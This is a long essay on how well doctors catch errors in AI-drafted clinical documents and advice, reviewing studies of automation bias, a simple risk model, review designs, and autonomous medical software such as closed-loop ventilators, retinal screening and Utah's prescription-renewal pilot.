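Suppose the draft of the man's discharge summary lists no known drug allergies, although the 2019 letter in his record mentions penicillin. The only remaining safeguard is the doctor who signs the summary. To correct the sentence, she has to suspect it, find the letter, judge which is right, and overrule the draft. Even after she finds the letter, judging can be hard, because the letter may describe a childhood rash that the drug didn't cause.

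The error goes uncorrected if the doctor fails at any of these four steps. If she succeeded at each one 80% of the time, and the steps were independent, she would correct only about 41% of the errors (0.8⁴).

### Why the steps fail

Readers usually need a clue to suspect an error. A resident who has misunderstood a case often writes a muddled note, which gives the next reader reason to doubt it, but a language model writes wrong sentences as smoothly as right ones. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a model's replies seem more credible. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly.

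Clinicians have less reason to check output that is usually right. If 2% of the statements in a 40-statement draft are wrong, a doctor who spends 30 seconds checking each one needs 20 minutes and finds, on average, less than one error. The pace of decisions in an ICU rarely leaves time for that. Checking only the parts that look doubtful is sensible, but it misses errors that look plausible.

Time pressure most impairs the search for the source. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites Skitka and colleagues, who argued from aviation research that people given an automated cue are less likely to look for other information. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that users defer more when an output is harder to verify.

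A doctor may fail to correct a machine's error even with the evidence in front of her, since she needs a reason to change a sentence but not to leave it alone. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, although they could read the tracings themselves.

### Wrong answers with convincing citations

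*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how well physicians judge and overrule a model that shows its sources. The paper's system, CORA, searches medical texts and answers questions with links to the passages it used. It generated the answers with Llama-4 Scout, an open model that newer models now outperform.

Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

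Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table, calculated from the published counts, groups the decisions by who was right at the start.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
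| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept that answer in 31 of 48 cases. When both had started wrong, no physician reached the right answer. Physicians therefore corrected CORA's errors only when they had already worked out the answer on their own, and a doctor who reads a finished draft before thinking the case through may never do that.

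Citations made a large difference to whether physicians held on to a right answer. They resisted CORA's wrong answer in 92.0% of cases (23 of 25) when none of the cited passages seemed to support it, but in only 34.8% (8 of 23) when at least one did. These groups are very small, but the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The first starts at 79.2%, and the second runs from 17.2% to 52.6%.

Physicians were also more likely to accept good advice when a citation seemed to support it. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases with such a citation and 34.0% without one. Physicians therefore barely distinguished right advice from wrong when a citation looked convincing, adopting right advice 77% of the time and wrong advice 65% of the time.

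Some trust in citations is reasonable. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% otherwise. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the misleading passages concerned the right disease or drug but lacked the specific evidence for the answer. A hurried reader can easily mistake such passages for support.

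The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused the deference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously. The experiment also had no group that saw the answers without citations, or that reconsidered the question without seeing CORA's answer, which might have corrected some errors by itself. The questions were multiple-choice and based on written dermatology cases. In one respect the physicians were probably more careful than they would be on a ward, because they had to commit to an answer first and then assess every source.

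### Deliberate errors in a model's advice

Researchers can measure the effect of bad advice more directly by planting errors in it. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the suggestions unchanged, while the other half received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three cases.

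The physicians who received unchanged suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose suggestions included planted errors. The 76.1% covers both cases with faulty suggestions and cases with sound ones. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound suggestions, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with errors. Some of these physicians may never have read the faulty suggestions, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

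An older kind of error test produced a much steeper fall in accuracy. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct; 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was fictitious and involved no language model, so these figures are better evidence about the radiologists' trust than about any real system.

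Both experiments compared bad advice with good advice, which exaggerates the harm of bad advice because part of each gap is the help that good advice would have given. Comparing bad advice with no advice measures the harm alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes such a comparison among 223 healthcare professionals, who were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI advice than with none.

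Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

Wrong output doesn't always mislead experts, though. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with help from a system that is not a language model. The system showed wrong predictions in 120 of them, and the team counted 12 cases of harm from adopting these predictions. The pathologists could look at the tissue itself, which may explain much of their success, whereas a doctor reviewing a discharge summary has to search for the evidence.

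### Harmful advice in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Clinicians may take more care with real patients than with written cases. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined AI Consult, the tool used at Penda Health's clinics, as it worked before the randomised trial began, when it ran on GPT-4o and gave advice when a clinical officer pressed a button. The study was a retrospective review of records, although Sivanathan and colleagues describe it as prospective. Kenyan physicians assessed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024.

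They judged that 115 of the model's responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate drug. The clinical officers appeared to adopt 67 of these (58%), 25 fully and 42 partly. Follow-up found no adverse outcomes in these patients, which is reassuring, but a true harm rate of up to about 4% could plausibly have produced none in 67 cases.

The officers seemed more willing to follow harmful advice than helpful advice. Their first notes contained a safety risk in 547 consultations, and the model's advice led them to remove it fully or partly in only 118 (22%). In another 362, the model gave helpful guidance but the officer did not follow it.

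These two percentages are not fully comparable. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the 37 harmful recommendations rated as major, they found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment the officer had already written down, rather than actively recommending something harmful. An officer who changes nothing counts as adopting an endorsement, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan. Part of the gap may therefore come from officers sticking to their plans, whatever the model advised. The patient is still no better off, because the tool was meant to catch the officer's mistake.

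### Proofreading a draft

In the experiments above, clinicians had a question to answer and the model proposed an answer. A doctor who signs a draft has to decide for herself which statements to question. If the draft is wrong about a patient's penicillin allergy, for example, she has to think to check it without being prompted. Clinicians who usually resist bad advice in a diagnostic experiment therefore won't necessarily catch the same error in a document.

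Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with replies to patients' messages. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions.

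According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 65% to 75% of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, so some must have edited a draft and still left its error in place. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

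Twenty physicians and four errors give only a rough estimate, and a doctor who knows her patient may notice things she would miss in a simulation. But the simulation made the task easier in some ways. More than a fifth of its drafts were faulty, whereas Mass General Brigham found that 7% of GPT-4's drafted replies would be unsafe if left unedited. People tend to watch less closely for rarer errors. A discharge summary is also longer than a reply to a message and draws on many more sources.

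*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that, in trials in real clinics, clinicians used few of these drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. The studies commonly measured message length and how much text clinicians changed, neither of which shows how many errors they removed. The residents who edited hospital summaries under time pressure, for example, changed a lot of text but left errors in.

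### When review makes the answer worse

Reviewers can also reject correct output, as they often did with CORA. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians' final answers were right in 82.6%. The physicians removed 31 of CORA's 92 errors but introduced 67 new ones. In 61 of these 67, the physician kept a wrong answer or switched to another wrong one even though CORA was right. In the other six, the physician started with the same right answer as CORA but switched to a wrong one.

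Much of this came from the otherwise sensible habit of doubting conclusions that lack visible evidence. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that this lack of evidence is often why physicians are sceptical of language models. When CORA's citations seemed not to support its answer and only one of CORA and the physician was right, caution led physicians to keep 23 correct answers of their own but also kept them from accepting 33 correct answers from CORA.

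Trials without citations support the same conclusion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial from late 2023 in which physicians diagnosed cases with either GPT-4 or conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium*'s summary, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues and one by Everett and colleagues in 2026, physicians improved with the model's help but did not clearly outperform the model alone, though this doesn't prove they did worse than it.

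The randomised trial in Kenya suggests that clinicians leave good advice unused in practice too. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 outputs that had triggered AI Consult's most serious alert. The experts rated 918 as safe or mostly safe and 42 as unsafe to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered only 284 of these decisions justified. Because so few outputs were unsafe, most of the other 716 decisions presumably left good advice partly or wholly unused.

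These results seriously challenge the assumption that a human check always adds safety. Accepting every CORA answer would have produced 36 more right answers than the physicians gave. However, the sample favoured CORA because the team used only questions for which its search had found enough material, fewer than half of the original set. Without review, all 92 of CORA's errors would have stood, compared with the 61 that remained after review. Whether skipping review would harm more patients depends on what the errors were.

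The physician, CORA or both were initially right in 692 of the 736 decisions (94%). Physicians reviewing CORA's answers could therefore have been more accurate than either alone if they had known when to defer to it. Knowing when to defer may be hardest for junior doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a model helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output greatly reduced the benefit. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions also misled inexperienced readers the most. An ICU resident alone at night therefore has the most to gain from a good model but is also the least protected against a bad answer.

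### What researchers have measured in intensive care

The closest ICU evidence comes from *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, in which three critical care physicians carefully reviewed a model's advice on breathing support in 20 selected cases. They judged that 95% of the recommendations followed the guidelines but agreed with only 65%. The explanations contained errors in three cases, all clinically significant in their view, and the model left out important information in six.

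So ICU specialists can find faults even in advice that follows the guidelines, at least when finding faults is their task. But the study did not plant errors, so we can't tell how many the physicians overlooked. They were also reviewing charts for research, which is very different from signing a note between emergencies. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which studied ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, recommends mandatory review by a senior physician because the models wrote more records with potential for serious harm than physicians did. It did not measure how many of those errors a senior physician would catch.

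Missed errors are also hard to count afterwards, because treatment based on a wrong judgement can make the judgement look right, as in the earlier example of too much norepinephrine. Liu and Duan (2024), in *Beware the self-fulfilling prophecy*, warn of the same effect when doctors insert a breathing tube because a model predicts the patient will need one.

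## How required expert completion changes the risk

In the studies of draft review, physicians caught between about a third and nearly all of the errors. The resulting risk to patients depends on how often drafts are dangerous, how quickly an error takes effect, and what the software requires the doctor to do before a draft can be used.

### A simple risk model

For a model that acts alone, the expected harm from one output is

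harm acting alone = p × i × s

where p is the probability that the output contains a potentially harmful error, i is the probability that such an error injures the patient, and s is the severity of the injury. Errors and injuries need separate terms because many errors never reach the patient. In the heart-tracing study described in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, but gave unnecessary drugs in only 10%.

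For a draft that a doctor reviews, the expected harm is

harm with drafting = (p × m × i × s) + c + d

Here m is the probability that the doctor misses the error, c is the harm done when the draft leads her to abandon a correct judgement, and d is the harm from waiting for her. c covers only cases where the draft contained no dangerous error, so that no mistake is counted twice. For example, a draft may accurately report that three colleagues blamed pneumonia for the man's breathlessness, and the doctor may then drop her correct suspicion of a clot.

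Suppose a hospital drafts 1,000 discharge summaries, and 120 contain an error that could cause harm. If reviewers catch 35% of these errors, 78 remain, compared with about 10 if they catch 92%.

These inputs are illustrative and come from three settings. The 120 matches the share of drafts in which Stanford's physicians saw any potential for harm, most of it mild and unlikely. The 35% is the best result for any of the four errors planted in replies to patients' messages. The 92% comes from the dermatology experiment with CORA. It is generous because it covers only physicians who already had the right answer and saw no citation supporting the wrong one.

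The term c can be as large as the errors that remain. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* tested an image classifier, which is not a language model, and recorded each clinician's diagnosis before and after the clinician saw its output. In 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46 cases (2.5% of all assessments), the classifier's output was also correct. Some clinicians might have changed their minds on a second look even without the classifier's output, but the same rate in 1,000 summaries would add 25 mistakes, more than twice the 10 that remain at 92% detection.

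Review therefore lowers the risk only if it prevents more harm than it causes. If reviewers detect 35% of errors, they remove 42, so 42 equally dangerous new mistakes would cancel the benefit. CORA's reviewers introduced more than twice as many errors as they removed.

### The same errors in a vasopressor order

An error in a discharge summary can take days to cause harm, which gives a pharmacist or family doctor time to notice it. Suppose staff who read the summary later catch half of the errors that get past review, and a fifth of the rest injure someone. The probability, i, that an error that gets past review injures someone is then 10%.

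Suppose the model writes 1,000 vasopressor orders, again with 120 dangerous errors. Norepinephrine acts within minutes, so later staff might catch only 5% of the errors in time. If half of the rest cause injury, i is 47.5%. These figures are also invented.

| Review | Errors remaining | Injuries, summaries | Injuries, vasopressor orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 12 | 57 |
| Catches 35% | 78 | 8 | 37 |
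| Catches 92% | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Weak review prevents about 4 injuries from the summaries and 20 from the orders, but waiting for review is also more dangerous for orders. A patient in shock can't wait an hour for treatment, while a summary usually can be delayed that long. If waiting for the doctor injured 2% of the patients who needed an order, that would add 20 injuries and cancel the benefit of weak review. At 92% detection, waiting would have to injure more than 5% of them to cancel the benefit.

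A fast-acting order therefore needs a review that is both accurate and quick. One way is for the doctor to decide before the need becomes urgent, for example by setting a target pressure and a maximum dose so that the nurse can adjust the pump within those limits.

### Five ways to involve the doctor

The table applies five designs to a norepinephrine order for the man with septic shock.

| Design | What the doctor does | How far researchers have tested it |
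|---|---|---|
| Sign-off of a finished draft | Approves or edits a complete order | Simulations with planted errors |
| Item-by-item confirmation | Ticks the dose, the target and each stated reason | Indirectly, through checks of citations |
| Blank fields | Enters the assessment, dose and plan herself | Indirectly, in a clinic study that withheld the model's plan |
| Own judgement first | Records her dose and reasons, then sees the draft | A randomised trial with written cases |
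| Information without advice | Decides from an organised record with no recommendation | Only in part, with advice withheld from patients but not from reviewers |

Of the possible designs, sign-off makes it easiest for experts to approve a system's output without thinking. Ye and colleagues warn that busy clinicians may ignore a system's suggestions or accept too many of them, even when the system is reasonably accurate.

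Item-by-item confirmation makes it harder to skip a line, but a tick doesn't show that the doctor checked the item. A hurried doctor can tick forty boxes in under a minute. Even real attention to each item may not be enough. CORA's users had to judge every cited passage, and they still adopted most of the wrong answers that a citation seemed to support. Confirmation also misses omissions if the items come from the draft, because a draft that leaves out the man's blood pressure tablets has no box for them. A fixed checklist with a line for medicines that the ICU has stopped would at least prompt the doctor to consider them.

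### Leaving the decision blank

If the draft has blank fields, the model might fill in the man's blood pressure readings, current infusion rate, lactate and urine output. The doctor has to enter why his blood pressure is still low, the new dose, and what to do if that dose doesn't work.

This design is best treated as a proposal with indirect support. The nearest study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), used a version of Google's AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system questioned 100 patients by text chat before urgent care appointments in Boston. Their clinicians received the transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses, but not the management plan the model had also written.

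The model's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Blinded reviewers found no significant difference between the model's plans and the clinicians' in appropriateness or safety, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. This suggests that leaving the plan to the clinician was sensible. It doesn't show that withholding the model's plan improved anything, because no comparison group received the plan. A supervising physician also watched every chat and corrected errors with the patient afterwards, a safeguard that few hospitals could afford routinely.

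Requiring a doctor to fill in a blank field doesn't ensure that the entry reflects the doctor's own judgement. A tired doctor could paste the draft into a second chatbot, ask for a dose and copy the reply. The software would record an expert decision, although two models had produced the whole order.

The second chatbot might not give an independent opinion either, especially if the doctor mentioned what she suspected. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published diagnostic cases to 21 configurations of eight models, first alone and then with a clinician's assessment attached. They told the models to do their own analysis. When the attached assessment lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often.

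The misleading assessments also included harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those that experts had rated as potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the difference suggests that hospitals would have to test each model for this. When Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and counted only steps that appeared in more than half of the replies, the average share of potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, a reduction that a doctor who asks a chatbot only once does not get.

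### Judging before the draft appears

A doctor who has recorded the dose she would give can compare it with the model's, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. Designers call this step a cognitive forcing function, an interruption that makes people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these steps reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, and that people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective steps are often the ones users find frustrating or cumbersome.

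The medical evidence is less favourable. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians work through up to six written cases with a customised GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other answered first, pasted their answers into the system and could then revise them.

Physicians who saw the model's analysis before answering scored 85% on average. Those who answered first averaged 75% unaided and 82% after seeing the analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). Among physicians who answered first, the score on those decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12.

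Part of the weakness may come from how the software passed the physicians' answers to the model. The model was meant to check the physicians independently, but it copied from them when they answered first. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. A system could avoid this by generating its draft without access to the doctor's answer and hiding the draft until she has saved her answer.

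Diagnosing a case before seeing a model's answer doesn't guarantee that a doctor stays independent of it. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called PULSE on 82 difficult hormone disorders. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case before they saw PULSE's answer, while three other junior specialists and three residents had it from the start. The two groups were similarly accurate, but the final answers of those who began alone followed PULSE more closely, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 compared with 0.29 to 0.75.

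These were small groups of different people, so individual habits could explain the gap. The design may also explain it. When someone reopens a finished case and the model's answer is the only new information, they may give that answer more weight than they would if they saw it among the original notes.

Recording a first judgement may therefore be useful partly for measurement. A hospital that has the doctor's first answer, the draft and the final version can count how often the draft led her to correct an error and how often it led her to make one. It needs the first answer to estimate c. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping these three records.

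### Guardrailed AMIE

A more restrictive design lets the model collect information but not give advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a guardrailed version of AMIE running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It questions a patient by text chat, while a second component checks each reply and rewrites any that contains a personal diagnosis or treatment recommendation. The system then writes a clinical note, with an assessment and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician can edit both and decides whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up.

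Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios with AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of the three was allowed to give advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had held each consultation, and other physicians rated the results.

| Result | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
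|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without personal advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Favourable rating of overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Reviewing an AMIE consultation took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

AMIE's lead owed little to the reviewing physicians' edits. The edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The physicians consistently corrected fabrications, and some of their edits served purposes that the ratings may not have captured, such as billing. They also had no training in the task and couldn't contact the patient. A good draft leaves more room for an edit to harm than to help, which may explain part of the decline. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that an expert's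 changes make a strong draft safer. All the authors work for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the human groups were working in an unfamiliar way.

The guardrail prevented the model from advising the patient, but the reviewing physician still received a complete diagnosis and plan, so her role was sign-off review. We therefore can't tell from the study whether doctors decide better when they receive the facts without the model's opinion. An ICU version that withheld advice from the doctor would gather only the man's doses, blood pressures, laboratory trends and the 2019 letter. It could still mislead the doctor if it left out the letter.

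### Errors that the model and the doctor share

Every design so far assumes that the doctor can see what the model got wrong. But the doctor and the model sometimes rely on the same faulty source, such as the accepted note that wrongly says the man responds well to fluid. A doctor who checks the next draft against that note will find that they match and may miss the error.

A small share of such errors can undo much of the benefit of careful review. Suppose 30 of the 120 dangerous errors come from notes that the doctor also trusts, and she catches none of them. If she catches 92% of the other 90, about 37 errors remain instead of 10, and her detection rate falls from 92% to 69%.

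People seem to allow too little for this overlap. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists treated their own information and an AI's prediction as statistically independent, although they gave the prediction too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a human alone or the AI alone, rather than to a human with AI assistance.

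This is a serious objection to completion as a general rule, although it comes from image predictions, not documents with many separate statements. In a discharge summary, the model can list the laboratory results and the doctor can decide about the tablets, so that each task goes to whichever does it better. Completion adds most when the doctor contributes information the model didn't have, such as her own examination of the patient or the nurse's uncharted remark about his mottled knees.

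### Conditions for effective completion

Completing drafts takes doctors time. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians who answered first and followed the instructions took 92 seconds longer per case than those who saw the model's output first. The German ICU physicians made about 47 medium-sized decisions per shift. An extra 92 seconds for each would add about 72 minutes, and an extra 92 seconds for all 474 decisions would add about 12 hours, the length of the whole shift. Required completion is therefore feasible only for a short list of decisions, chosen by how badly an error would harm the patient and how often the model gets that item wrong. Doctors also need a way to order treatment in an emergency without finishing the form.

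The expert who completes the draft needs to know enough to disagree with it, and good results on ordinary cases don't prove that she does. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which readers at all three levels of experience were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced readers did far worse than the most experienced, and even the middle group's accuracy fell to 24.8%. A department that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would have thought the three groups almost equally safe.

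Planting errors would show how the designs differ in the number of mistakes doctors miss. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes training for sepsis care that includes simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, an independent first assessment, and a pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with bedside findings. The effect of this training on missed errors in an ICU still needs to be measured. A hospital could start by removing a drug allergy from some simulated discharge summaries and counting how many doctors restore it under each design.

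## What medical software has had to show before acting alone

Some medical software already acts without a clinician approving each output. Certain ventilators adjust themselves, software screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist looking at the images, and Utah is testing an AI system that may eventually renew prescriptions by itself. None of these systems treats septic shock, but they show how narrowly hospitals and regulators have defined the tasks software may do alone, and what evidence they have accepted.

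### Ventilators that adjust themselves

A closed-loop system measures how a patient responds to its current settings, adjusts them, and measures again. INTELLiVENT-ASV is a closed-loop ventilator mode that runs on formulas rather than a language model. *ACTiVE*, an appraisal on the critical care website The Bottom Line, describes how the mode uses the carbon dioxide in the patient's exhaled breath to adjust how much air he gets per minute. A formula then finds the combination of breath size and breathing rate that takes the least work. The mode uses his oxygen saturation to adjust the oxygen supply and the pressure that keeps his lungs open between breaths.

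Clinicians choose the targets. The preset saturation target would be 88% to 94% for the man with septic shock and acute respiratory distress syndrome, and 95% to 99% for a patient with a brain injury. Staff can override these presets at any time. When the system reduces its support, it keeps checking the patient and restores the previous level if his breathing weakens, his saturation falls or his circulation becomes unstable. It can't give him drugs, and a doctor still decides when to remove the breathing tube.

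*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, which randomised adults in seven Dutch and Swiss ICUs within an hour of starting ventilation. The analysis compared 602 patients on the automated mode with 599 for whom staff adjusted the ventilator under a strict protocol. Over 28 days, the median time alive and off the ventilator was 16.7 days with automation and 16.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

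Automation did keep patients in better ranges of ventilation, although only 13% of patients had enough data for this comparison. Severe oxygen shortage was also less common (16.0% compared with 21.1%), but the difference was no longer significant after the team corrected for the number of outcomes tested. As with the AI tool in Kenya, care improved by the experts' standards, but patients did not measurably benefit.

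The team designed the trial to detect a benefit rather than to prove equal safety, so The Bottom Line goes too far in concluding that the trial establishes the safety of automated ventilation. Within 28 days, 37.2% of patients died with automation and 36.5% without it, and the confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.86 to 1.25) allows for a death rate up to a quarter higher with automation. The trial also excluded patients with severe obesity or with nerve and muscle diseases that prolong ventilation.

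The stronger case for automation may be the work it saves. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, an earlier study of 24 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with the automated mode and 17 without it. The automated mode also kept oxygen saturation in the best range 78% of the time, compared with 44% for conventional ventilation. But it delivered slightly larger breaths (7.9 mL per kg, compared with 7.2), and smaller breaths are safer for these patients.

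### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina in a primary care office. It gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images, as *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes. It looks only for diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild. Patients who test positive should see an eye specialist, and those who test negative should be screened again in a year.

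The developers tested the system on the people it was meant for. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics, all with no history of the eye disease. Clinic staff learned to use the system under a standard training protocol. An independent reading centre graded more extensive photographs and scans of the same eyes, which gave the team a reference diagnosis that did not depend on the software.

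The team had set thresholds in advance of 85% for sensitivity (the share of affected people the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of unaffected people it clears). The system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. But the confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.8%, so the true value could be below the threshold.

In the trial, 23.8% of participants had the condition. Among 1,000 people with the same prevalence, the system would correctly refer about 208, miss 30 and send 71 to a specialist unnecessarily. Those errors are tolerable largely because the specialist examines everyone with a positive result before treating them, and most of those whom the system misses can return for another screening. In about 4% of cases, the system can't get a usable image and a specialist has to examine the patient instead.

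The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no comparable predecessor. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. When the company later paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera, it funded a new preregistered study rather than rely on the old results. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes this study, which took place at eight clinics in 2023 with FDA advice on the endpoints. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on three prospective studies that tested a competing system, AEYE-DS, on more than 1,200 patients.

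### Prescription renewals in Utah

The Utah pilot is closer to using a language model in a hospital, because its system uses generative AI and questions patients in a chat. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms that the developer, Doctronic, agreed with the state in October 2025. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a patient on a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

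A patient first proves his identity and uploads a photograph of his pill bottle or prescription label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and new illnesses. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, the system must pass the request to a physician. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

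The list of about 190 drugs includes vitamins and antihistamines, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide, which can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Common blood pressure tablets are also on the list, so after leaving hospital, the man with septic shock could photograph his old bottle and ask for more. Unless he mentioned it, the system would probably not learn that the ICU had stopped the tablets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and slides from the State of Utah later listed better record access among the changes to the pilot.

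Human review is meant to shrink in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the renewal reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Some reports give terms that the signed agreement does not support. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first limit as 250 prescriptions per drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases.

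In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that every refill requires clinical reassessment and that patients without it could stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases.

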